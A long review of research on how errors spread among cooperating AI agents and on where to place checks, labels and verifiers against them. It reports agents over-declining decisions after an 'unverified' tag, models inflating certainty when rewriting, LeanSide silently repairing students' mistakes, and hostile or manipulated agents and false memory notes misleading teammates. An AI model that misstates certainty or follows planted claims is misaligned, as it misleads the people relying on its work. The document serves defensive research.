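Running code covers more. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system kernel for three types of processor. Whether a build succeeds doesn't depend on any agent's opinion, but a successful build is little evidence about compiler faults that Linux's code doesn't trigger.

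Stronger evidence is available for fewer claims, and a model often has to translate a claim before it can be checked. Translation reintroduces some of the judgement that the check was meant to avoid. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tested such translations in Lean, a formal language for writing mathematics so that software can verify the proofs. Of 314 translated statements that Lean accepted as proved, 22.9% were trivial, in the form X = X. Another 33.4% had real mathematical structure, but a small manual audit included six of these and found that none captured the original problem. The study estimates that only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original problems. This estimate is rough because the audit had one annotator and covered 45 examples.

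Translation can also hide the errors that a verifier should find. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proof steps into Lean. In tests, experts found unfaithful translations for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the system had repaired the student's mistake, so Lean would check a correct step that the student never wrote. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, which leaves two matrices that cannot be multiplied. Lean rejects such a statement as malformed, so the system revises it until Lean accepts it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

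### A proof checker for a thousand agents

In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. The agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps theorems in a graph and lets an agent split a hard statement into smaller ones for others to prove.

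In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. One agent led the other 999. They shared notes and tasks in a database, checked their proofs with Lean and submitted them to a common repository, where a grader checked them again. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. However, it had a head start, because the researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind them and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary theorems, from the earlier proof.

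This is strong evidence that grounding can work in a large agent population. An agent can build on a finished theorem without trusting whoever proved it, however many agents contributed, because Lean has checked the proof. In the model of spread, a good proof checker brings β close to zero for false theorems, and a low β matters most where many agents read one another's work.

Lean checks the agents' proofs but not everything they write to one another. In the first project, the shared plan included an estimate that the remaining work on a major theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks. The agents finished it that evening. Lean cannot check such an estimate, and an agent that trusted it might have chosen to work on something else.

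Agents could also build on unproved statements, some of which turned out to be false, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before work on it began. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. Before anyone had written a proof that relied on it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about. That evening, a reviewer realised that it had approved another false lemma because of an algebra mistake. Such errors waste work, but they can't end up in the finished proof, because every lemma in it must itself be proved.

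A wrongly stated goal is more dangerous. If its author accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, Lean will accept a valid proof of a statement that applies to no numbers. The proof checker cannot detect the mistake because it has no access to what the author meant.

For the Fermat proof, a separate program confirmed that the final statement was identical to one in a reference file that relied only on Mathlib, Lean's main public library. Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 of them and then built the whole proof as a single project. The build would have failed if the theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the team ran the proof through a second, independently written checker.

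Few projects have a famous theorem with a ready-made statement to compare against. For new theorems, the platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires a person to confirm the goal, its definitions and the main milestones one by one, while agents may add other lemmas freely. To help readers who don't know Lean, an agent that has not seen the original text translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares this translation with the original. In one example, the translation showed that the statement also covered the case n = 0, which a reader might have overlooked. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks and papers into Lean, also has a human expert decide whether a statement is faithful, because models that review statements can share the mistakes of the model that wrote them.

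### When the evidence misleads

A check against a source carries over the source's errors. If a company corrects its accounts in a later filing, a verifier with the older filing will approve the old figure and reject the new one. Marin's chance-level result on true and false answers has the same cause, because closeness to a source doesn't measure truth. An agent can also have old information when the database is current. Minutes after the Fermat proof was complete, one agent was still working from an earlier download in which the last step was unproved. It learned that the proof was complete by querying the platform again.

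A verifier that treats missing support as a refutation can also reject true claims that its source doesn't cover. Suppose a team writes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and the source covers 80% of the true ones. The verifier would reject the other 180 true claims. If revision made half of these wrong, the team would lose 90 correct claims. Even if the verifier caught all 100 false claims and revision repaired 70 of them, accuracy would fall from 90% to 88%.

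A verifier that ignores missing evidence can miss invented details, because often no source contradicts them. How much a claim's absence from a source counts against it depends on how likely the source would be to include it if it were true. Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true, and a source never supports false claims. If the source contains 95% of true claims of this kind, the claim's absence lowers its probability to 31%. If the source contains only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 88%. A reference missing from a nearly complete catalogue is therefore suspicious, but an explanation for a company's higher costs may be true even if the company's filing does not give one.

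Formal systems can distinguish exactly between a disproved statement and an unproved one. On Prove2Me, an agent must prove a statement's negation to show that the statement is false. The study of Lean as a judge likewise treats a statement without a proof as unresolved, since the search for a proof can fail even when the statement is true.

A citation can also be genuine and still fail to support its claim. The Writer could cite the filing as the source for the supply chain disruptions, and a program that checks only whether the filing exists would approve the citation. The verifier has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the exact claim, including the year and the cause. The same failure occurs in mathematics when a proof is valid but proves a different statement from the one in the original problem.

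### Text that the agents wrote themselves

Retrieval can make agents' own writing look like outside evidence if that writing is in the collection being searched. Suppose a team saves an approved report that wrongly gives a figure as 8.3%, one agent summarises the report, and another quotes the summary in a memo. A verifier that searches for the 8.3% figure will find three documents that agree, but only because the summary and the memo repeat the report's mistake.

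Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, showed that false claims can outlast the conversation in which they began. They altered one agent so that it believed and argued for false statements. When other agents stored the conversation and retrieved it later, the false claims still influenced their answers, even when the altered agent was no longer active. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents, but false claims can still spread this way wherever agents retrieve one another's conversations as knowledge.

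Newer evidence comes from single conversations, where earlier turns can play the same role. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested 12-turn conversations with nine synthetic users. Language models scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far it endorsed an unsupported belief. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention, but a single safety instruction at the start did about as well, with a difference of only 0.03 points. With 27 conversations, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two. It also did not involve a team of agents, so it cannot show whether a single instruction would still work after many agents had stored and retrieved a claim.

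Several agents can appear to confirm a claim independently when they have all read the same record, as happened in the Fermat project. Just after the last step, four agents each checked the theorem's status and found it marked as proved, but they had all read the same entry on the same platform. One agent told the project's readers to describe the theorem only as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Its plan for that check included making sure that no theorem depended on itself through a chain of other theorems. If two theorems each assumed the other, both could pass when checked separately, although neither would have a proof.

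Teams that work with ordinary documents can apply the same test by tracing each claim back to a source that no agent in the team wrote. VeriTrail's search for support in the original text does this, as long as the workflow keeps that text. A simpler rule is to exclude the agents' own output when a verifier searches for evidence. This rule is harder to apply on the web, where an outside page may repeat something one of the agents published.

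## Where and when to place the checks

In the financial pipeline, a check right after the Researcher's step would test the $71.2 billion figure before other agents built on it, whereas the Reviewer's check comes at the end. Singh and Pawar measured how much the earlier position helps. They gave the pipeline 140 assignments based on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, and planted two or three errors in each, for a total of 346.

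### Checks at every handoff

In the first experiment, two detectors examined each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Errors found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
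| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell most at the first handoff, where the Analyst turns figures into growth rates and ratios. It barely changed at the last handoff, because the Reviewer only edits. Singh and Pawar conclude that 23.7% of the errors reached the final report undetected.

Some of those errors may have disappeared. In a later run without checks, which used a different model, 92.2% of the planted errors were still present after the Analyst's step, 65.9% after the Writer's and 60.7% at the end. No detector can flag a figure that an agent has left out. But a wrong growth rate can remain after the figure it was calculated from is removed, and a program that matches numbers may not recognise it. The table therefore shows how many errors a check can find at each stage, but not whether the others are hidden or gone.

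Checking early doesn't make up for missing evidence either. When four other models checked the Researcher's output without sources, their detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They found 71 to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a large company's costs still look plausible when raised by 13%.

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the Reviewer, and one had a check at each of the three handoffs.

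| Result | No check | End check | Handoff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks lowered the quality score by 0.51 compared with the end check. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, so false alarms were not the reason. In 87 cases, the check removed a wrong figure but the next agent did not carry over the correction, which left a gap in the report. The score measured only internal consistency, so it penalised such gaps but not false figures that fitted the rest of the text.

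The true loss may be smaller. The end check could not change the report, so the 0.28-point difference between the end check and no check must be due to chance. The loss from the handoff checks, compared with no check, was 0.23 points, which is smaller than that chance difference.

### How much of the gain comes from timing

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a team verifies at all. But their end check could only report errors, while their handoff checks could also lead to corrections. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of being able to correct errors.

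A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back with the right figures. The first experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect. The program found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text, so if the Reviewer had removed all of these, at most 32.9% would have survived. Being able to correct errors could therefore account for about 25 of the 42 points between the end check and the handoff checks. This estimate favours the end check, because a late correction must also fix every calculation and conclusion that relied on the wrong figure.

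Two other features of the experiment favour early checks. Every planted error entered after the Researcher's step, so the results leave out the Analyst's and Writer's own mistakes, such as the invented supply chain disruptions. Only a later check could catch those. The checks also had access to reference answers, whereas a real team would first have to find the right row and year in a filing.

The three handoff checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped each check to predict how many errors get past all three:

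0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This would be valid if each rate applied only to errors that the earlier checks had missed, but the rates appear to cover all 346 errors. Together, the three checks flagged 76.9% of the errors and missed 23.1%, more than twice the predicted share. Later agents happened to drop some of these missed errors, so only 16.2% survived to the final reports.

The first check flagged about 261 errors, and the other two added only five. If a number-matching program misses an error because of its format, such as 71200 instead of $71.2 billion, it is likely to miss that error again. The agents' failures are not independent either. *Maat* (2026), which also proposes checks at handoffs, treats multiplying success rates along a pipeline as only a rough intuition, because later agents reuse earlier output.

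The third check's rate is low partly because only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text when it ran. This is a simpler explanation than Singh and Pawar's, which is that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. If everything the check flagged was among the remaining errors, it found about 43% of them, compared with 78% for the first check and 74% for the second on the same basis. Errors do seem harder to find in the Writer's prose, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw rates.

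In this pipeline, one check after the first step provided almost all the benefit. A second check would probably add more if it used different evidence or a different method.

### The first step or the last

Tests on a wider range of workflows suggest that the last step needs a check most. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults at each step of more than 100 automatically generated workflows and reran the later steps. They replaced instructions, removed context or substituted wrong outputs, in proportions taken from a study of real failures. Faults in the last step damaged the final answer most, followed by faults in the first step.

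Faults in the middle steps did the least damage, because later agents often repaired them. No later agent can repair a fault in the last step, and a misread instruction in the first step can affect everything that follows. Steps that combined many inputs were also vulnerable, but the number of other steps that read a step's output made little difference. The resulting rule is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the available checks run out. With the same number of checks, this rule produced more accurate answers than random or evenly spaced placement.

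The value of a check depends on how much damage a fault does, which Ro and colleagues measured, and how easily the check finds it, which Singh and Pawar measured. Suppose faults in the first step ruin the answer half the time and a check catches 75% of them. The check then saves about 38 answers per 100 faults. If faults in the last step ruin the answer 90% of the time but a check catches only 30% of them, it saves 27. When the last step produces code that a computer can run, the check may catch 80% and save 72. A written report may therefore need its most careful check early, while a program may need it at the end.

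In a debate, the agents' replies to one another need checking as well as their first answers, and a good time to do this is right after the first exchange. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that errors peaked in the second round, when agents first responded to one another. Later rounds had fewer new errors, but more of them were failed attempts to recover.

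It can be better to wait before intervening, since agents sometimes correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that selects a browser's address bar instead of the departure field in a travel form. Waiting may make an intervention unnecessary, but it wastes time and computing if the agent doesn't notice its mistake. In a team, waiting seems reasonable only while no other agent can read the output.

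A check can also run in the background. Ro and colleagues let later agents start work before the check finished and discarded that work if the earlier output failed the check. Across three benchmarks, this shortened the average time to a verified result by 22 to 49%.

### Supervisors and the cost of waiting

A check's place in the network matters as well as its timing. Xie and colleagues found that an error spreads much further from a supervisor than from a worker. But when they planted errors with a worker, the shares of agents affected were 9.7% and 15.9%, below the 25% that one carrier represents in a team of four. So in many runs even the worker that received the error can't have passed it on, perhaps because the supervisor never called on it, and the low figures don't prove that supervisors are good at rejecting errors.

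A check on the supervisor's outgoing messages still protects the most readers. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.67 for a supervisor with four workers. With that value in the spread model, a check that stops 80% of the errors in the supervisor's messages reduces βρ(A) from 1.34 to 0.60. The same check on one worker's messages reduces it only to 1.20.

Xie and colleagues also varied when they corrected the error. By the time they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the team had produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of output containing it, respectively. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction. But the measure includes only rounds before the intervention, so it would rise with any delay. It shows how much text a late correction has to undo, but not whether the correction is more likely to fail.

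### When a late correction overshoots

A late correction can also create a new error. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this with methods from control theory. Let e be the error in an agent's estimate and α the strength of the correction. If the verifier sees an estimate that is ℓ rounds old, the error follows the rule

e(t + 1) = e(t) − α × e(t − ℓ)

Suppose an agent's cost figure has been $10 billion too high for several rounds when the corrections begin. The table shows the error in billions of dollars after each round.

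| Round | No delay, α = 0.8 | Two-round delay, α = 0.3 | Two-round delay, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 21.5 |

In the last column, the verifier issues an $8 billion cut three times because it is still reacting to the original figure. By the time it receives a figure that shows any improvement, the estimate is already $14 billion too low. The estimate then swings to $21.5 billion too high, and the swings keep growing. A smaller correction with the same delay overshoots a little and then settles.

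The error dies away only if α is greater than 0 and less than

2 × sin(π / (4ℓ + 2))

This limit falls as the delay grows, so a slower verifier must make weaker corrections. The limit is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two rounds and 0.285 with five.

Itkin tested six models on eight numerical questions. A program calculated each correction from the true answer, and Itkin instructed the agents to follow it without using their own knowledge. With α at 0.5 and a five-round delay, the group's estimate was clearly too high at one point and clearly too low at another in 96 to 100% of runs for five models and 58% for the sixth. Without a delay, this happened in 0 to 4% of runs. The test shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but the program imposed the correction rule, so the test doesn't show that ordinary verifiers behave this way.

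Itkin then tried a more realistic setting with 400 factual questions. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier with reference evidence responded either immediately or after a five-round delay. The delay hardly changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 11.8% to 11.1% on one set of questions and stayed at 7.8% on the other. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not determine whether the delay made their answers less stable.

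Itkin shows that factual answers can oscillate when something keeps pushing agents towards an error, even though a statement cannot be more correct than true. In one example, the error rises from 0 to 2, falls back to 0 and starts again without ever becoming negative. The experiment therefore does not show that grounding makes delays harmless.

In the model, each correction specifies how much an agent should change its value. Agents could avoid the overshoot in the table if the verifier sent the right value instead, because an agent that receives "the figure is $63.1 billion" late, or three times, still ends up with the right figure.

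### Choosing where to use a few verifiers

Itkin also gives a rule for placing a fixed number of verifiers in a network where agents influence one another equally in both directions. The rule aims to reduce a measure called coherence, which is roughly how far random disturbances push the agents' beliefs from the truth. It places one verifier at a time, each time choosing the remaining agent where a verifier would reduce coherence the most. The rule is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

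In an example with three tightly connected groups of five agents, joined in a chain, eight verifiers placed by the rule lowered coherence from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most connections lowered it only to 2.9. The rule apparently put its first three verifiers in three different groups. Two verifiers close together protect many of the same agents, so the best-connected agents are not always the best places for verifiers when a network has several groups.

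Itkin has not tested the rule with language models. The rule also doesn't account for delays, and the placement with the lowest coherence doesn't always produce the smallest error when the disturbance is constant.

A team that votes has to choose which verdicts to check. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates the best choice for nine agents that vote yes or no. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases shared bad evidence raises this to 80%. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict. Without checks, 11.57% of verdicts are wrong. Checking the cases with the closest votes, about 26% of the total, reduces this to 7.93%, while the same number of random checks reduces it to 9.06%.

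The order reverses if bad evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time. Checking close votes leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, and random checks leave 9.41%. The best policy checks unanimous votes first and leaves 6.73%. About one unanimous verdict in four is false. In 12.1% of cases (0.9 × 0.8⁹), conditions are normal and all nine agents are right, and in 3.9% (0.1 × 0.9⁹), the evidence is bad and all nine are wrong.

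The verifier must not rely on the same bad evidence as the agents. In this example, shared bad evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time. If it always misleads the verifier, checking every verdict leaves 11.80% wrong, slightly more than checking none. A team whose agents all read the same document should therefore check some unanimous verdicts against a different source.

Every check also uses computing power that an agent could have used to do its own task better. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a pipeline with a fixed budget for the text its agents read and write. In this model, a handoff check is worthwhile only if the verifier and a possible retry prevent more failures than the next agent could prevent with the same budget.

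### Acting before the agents speak

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, move the intervention to before the conversation starts. Their program, HalluProp, predicts which agent is most likely to give a false answer. It estimates each agent's own risk from how well its role fits the question, and the chance that an error will pass along each connection. It then combines them:

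total risk = 1 − (1 − own risk) × (1 − chance of transfer × sender's risk)

If an agent has a risk of 0.2 on its own and reads one sender with a risk of 0.5, and errors pass between them with probability 0.4, its total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Each additional sender adds another factor to the product. The program repeats the calculation so that risk can spread across several connections.

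Lin and colleagues tested this on teams of three to seven agents, using three sets of questions and four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The agent that HalluProp ranked as riskiest gave a wrong answer in 83.9% of cases. Removing that agent's outgoing connections gave the team an average accuracy of 63.6%, while turning it into a cautious reviewer that checks what others write and admits uncertainty gave 67.6%. GUARDIAN, a method that looks for errors in the agents' actual conversation, reached 63.5%, and ordinary debate reached 55.7%.

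Lin and colleagues do not report the accuracy of teams without an intervention, so the gain over doing nothing is unknown. They also deliberately gave some agents misleading roles, such as expertise in the wrong subject or instructions to behave badly. Making such an agent a reviewer replaces its faulty instructions, which probably explains part of the improvement, so teams with sensible roles may gain less. The riskiest agent accounted for only 41.4% of the agents that gave wrong answers, so most of the agents that gave wrong answers remained in place.

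The prediction was wrong in about one case in six, and silencing an agent that was right can be expensive. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) measured the effect of removing the message that one agent sends to the next. On BIRD, a set of database questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points. On L2W, another task, the gain was only 1.7 points, measured on just 16 items. Removing a correct message lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Removal therefore pays off only if the share of removed messages that are really wrong is greater than

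loss / (loss + gain)

The study puts this threshold at about 66% for BIRD and 94% for L2W. If HalluProp's 83.9% carried over to these tasks, removing the flagged messages would raise accuracy on the affected questions by about 6 points for BIRD and lower it by about 3 points for L2W.

The researchers also tried leaving the message in place and adding a warning. A general warning helped a little, and pointing to the exact error helped most. Pointing to the wrong place did not improve accuracy. The researchers knew where the errors were, so these gains are an upper limit for a verifier that has to find the errors itself.

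## Labelling claims with confidence and origin

A label leaves a claim in place but gives the next agent more information about it. Different labels can record different information about the same claim, such as the Researcher's figure of $71.2 billion.

| Label | Example | Who produces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | "90% sure" | The agent that makes the claim | The agent is sure and wrong |
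| Status | Confirmed, contradicted or unknown | A check against evidence or earlier claims | The check confirms a false claim |
| Origin and dependence | Taken from this year's filing; the 8.3% depends on it | A program or agent that records sources and links | A source or link is missing |

One label can't replace another, because an agent may be 90% sure of a figure that nobody has checked, and a figure with a complete record of its origin can still be false.

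### What the receiving agent has to do

A label reduces adoption only if the reader treats the claim differently because of it. An Analyst that receives a figure marked as unknown can look it up in the filing, leave it out, or use it and mark the resulting growth rate as unknown too. If it passes on the 8.3% without a mark, the label has had no effect, and the Writer cannot tell that the figure was ever in doubt.

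*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested which labels agents act on. An agent decided on access requests using a stored note about a user called Alice, who had permission only to view. When the note stated flatly that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Falsely attributing the claim to an official system of record made no difference. Changing the wording to "Alice is probably an admin" cut the rate to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. The agents responded far more to the wording than to the stated origin. A record of origin is therefore of little use if the author of a claim can type it in, so a program should write it instead.

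The results for "unverified" tags are more mixed than Kwon's conclusion that agents ignore them. In another version of the access test, a tag placed after a flat statement reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It barely affected Llama and had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. The tag also made some agents too cautious. When the note was correct, Haiku still declined to decide in 74% of cases and Sonnet in 42%.

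An explicit order not to trust the note stopped the models from wrongly granting any request, but it also made them all decline every request when the note was correct, because they had no other information. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory to consult, they decided every case correctly, even without the order. The scenarios were few and artificial, and the directory was always right. Still, the results show why labels need to be paired with a second source, since marking a claim "unknown" is useful only if the agent can find out more.

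Developers can also set how an agent responds to a label instead of leaving the response to the agent. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues use a program that extracts arguments from a discussion and updates each agent's position by a fixed rule. One setting controls how strongly new evidence counts, and another controls how firmly the agent holds to its starting view. They built the program to study deliberation, not to stop errors, but the same approach would make an agent's response to a label predictable.

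### Hedges get lost in rewriting

In ordinary text, the only confidence label is often a hedge such as "may" or "probably", and agents in a pipeline constantly rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite.

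Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The models then raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average was roughly right, but many individual claims were still stated with too much or too little certainty.

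In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the important parts of a text 100 times. In a news article, hedges had a half-life of one step, while many of the facts they qualified survived. That figure is rough because the article contained only two hedges and the instruction encouraged cuts. A second experiment, which gives better evidence, used ten texts about artificial sweeteners. They started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended close to 4.4. Because tentative texts became firmer and emphatic ones milder, readers could tell almost nothing from the final wording about how certain the original had been.

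Programs that summarise conversations for an agent's memory can cause the same loss. Kwon tested five wordings of a hedged remark and found that two such products, mem0 and LangMem, turned all five into statements of fact, while a store that kept the original sentences preserved the hedge each time. Telling the summarising model to keep hedges reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%.

A separate data field avoids this problem, because a program can copy it unchanged from one message to the next. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) studied an agent pipeline without such a field and found that stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims all came out with equal confidence. But Kwon's results suggest that some models overlook a tag beside a confident sentence. A sensible design, which none of these studies tested, would store the label as data and have a program write it into the claim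 whenever an agent reads the claim, as in "the figure may be $71.2 billion, but nobody has confirmed it".

### Agents that tell one another how sure they are

Stated confidence can also be used to weight agents' votes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a voting rule that converts each agent's confidence into a weight and picks the answer with the largest total weight. Suppose two agents give the company's costs as $71.2 billion with a weight of 0.4 each, and a third gives $63.1 billion with a weight of 0.9. The $63.1 billion answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8, although it would lose an ordinary vote.

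This helps only if the more confident agent is more often right. Ideally, confidence is calibrated, so that claims an agent rates as 80% likely are true 80% of the time. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw scores often failed to show which of two disagreeing agents was more likely to be right. Platt scaling, which converts raw scores into probabilities using a curve fitted to past results, was a fairly robust remedy.

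In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. In their mathematical model, an ordinary debate leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged from round to round. Weighting answers by confidence makes that belief rise, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

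In tests with five agents on six sets of questions, these debates beat ordinary debate by 1 to 8 points. Nine of the twelve gains over a simple majority vote were 2 points or less. Some of the improvement came from the training itself, so the fairest comparison is with agents that had similar training without the confidence reward, with both groups starting from a deliberately varied set of answers. In that comparison, confidence added a median of about 1 point, which is a small gain for a method that requires retraining the agents.

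A more serious objection is that an agent can be confidently wrong, or lie. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested teams in which some agents may send anything at all, a condition that computer scientists call a Byzantine fault. They compared two methods. CP-WBFT, an earlier method, relies on the confidence that senders report. In the researchers' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each receiver judges the answers for itself:

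1. Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores each one, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, giving more weight to higher scores, and the process repeats.

The network needs enough connections for information to keep flowing after these deletions. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Otherwise, discarding F messages could cut a group off from the others.

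Lee and colleagues set F to 3 and tested teams of seven for six rounds. The hostile agents sent a weaker model's answers and claimed 100% confidence in them.

| Team and task, every agent connected to every other | Strong agents before | After, using claimed confidence | After, using receivers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 weaker agents, 1 hostile; mathematics | 81% | 50% | 78% |
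| 4 GPT-5, 2 weaker agents, 1 hostile; commonsense | 83 to 85% | 17% | 82% |
| 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 hostile; competition mathematics | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The comparison favours the alternative over CP-WBFT, because the attack targets the exact number CP-WBFT relies on and the hostile agents did not try to write answers that would score well under the alternative. In all three rows, the strong agents would have done better if they had ignored the other agents. The strong agents' messages mainly helped weaker teammates, whose performance rose from 26% to 34% on the first task.

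The mathematical guarantee has a similar limit. It ensures that every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, but a high-scoring answer can still be false. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident receiver can give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. When the receiver judges messages on arrival, the sender no longer controls the label, but the receiver still needs evidence or ability that the sender lacks.

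### A layer that tracks every claim

Xie and colleagues' defence, which reduced spread in the epidemic model described earlier, gives claims a status before the next agent reads them. It is a program that sits between the agents and intercepts every message. It keeps a graph in which each point is a claim, with its source and time, and each link shows that one claim supports or contradicts another. New claims start out untrusted. The layer works as follows:

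1. A language model splits the message into claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed. If they imply it, it is green. If they contradict it, it is red. Otherwise it is yellow.
3. One of three policies decides what happens to yellow claims. The low-intervention policy forwards them with an uncertainty tag. The balanced policy verifies only those from hubs, such as agents that summarise or make decisions. The strict policy verifies them all against outside evidence.
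4. Verification turns a yellow claim green or red, or leaves it yellow if the evidence does not settle the matter.
5. If any claim is red, the layer holds back the whole message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.
6. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes claims that are still red. It forwards those that are still yellow with a high-risk tag, but does not add them to the confirmed record.

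Suppose the Researcher writes that the company's costs were $65.7 billion last year and $71.2 billion this year. The record already contains last year's figure, so the first claim is green and the second is yellow. Under the strict policy, the layer looks up this year's filing, finds $63.1 billion and turns the second claim red. It sends the message back to the Researcher with the figure from the filing, and nothing goes to the Analyst. The Researcher corrects the claim and resubmits the message. The new claim passes, and the Analyst calculates a fall of about 4%.

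Under the low-intervention policy, the Analyst would receive the $71.2 billion figure with a tag. The same would probably happen under the balanced policy, because the Researcher is not a hub. The balanced policy might verify the Writer's summary later, after the false figure had been used to produce a growth rate and an explanation.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks, using planted claims that were plain or disguised in one of two ways. Plain claims rarely spread even without a defence, so the disguised ones are the better test. The table shows the share of runs whose final output did not contain the planted claim. The figures for runs without a defence are averages from a separate set of runs.

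| Framework and disguise | No defence | Low-intervention | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, first | 1% | 85.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| MetaGPT, second | 11% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, first | 2% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 100% |
| AutoGen, second | 1% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
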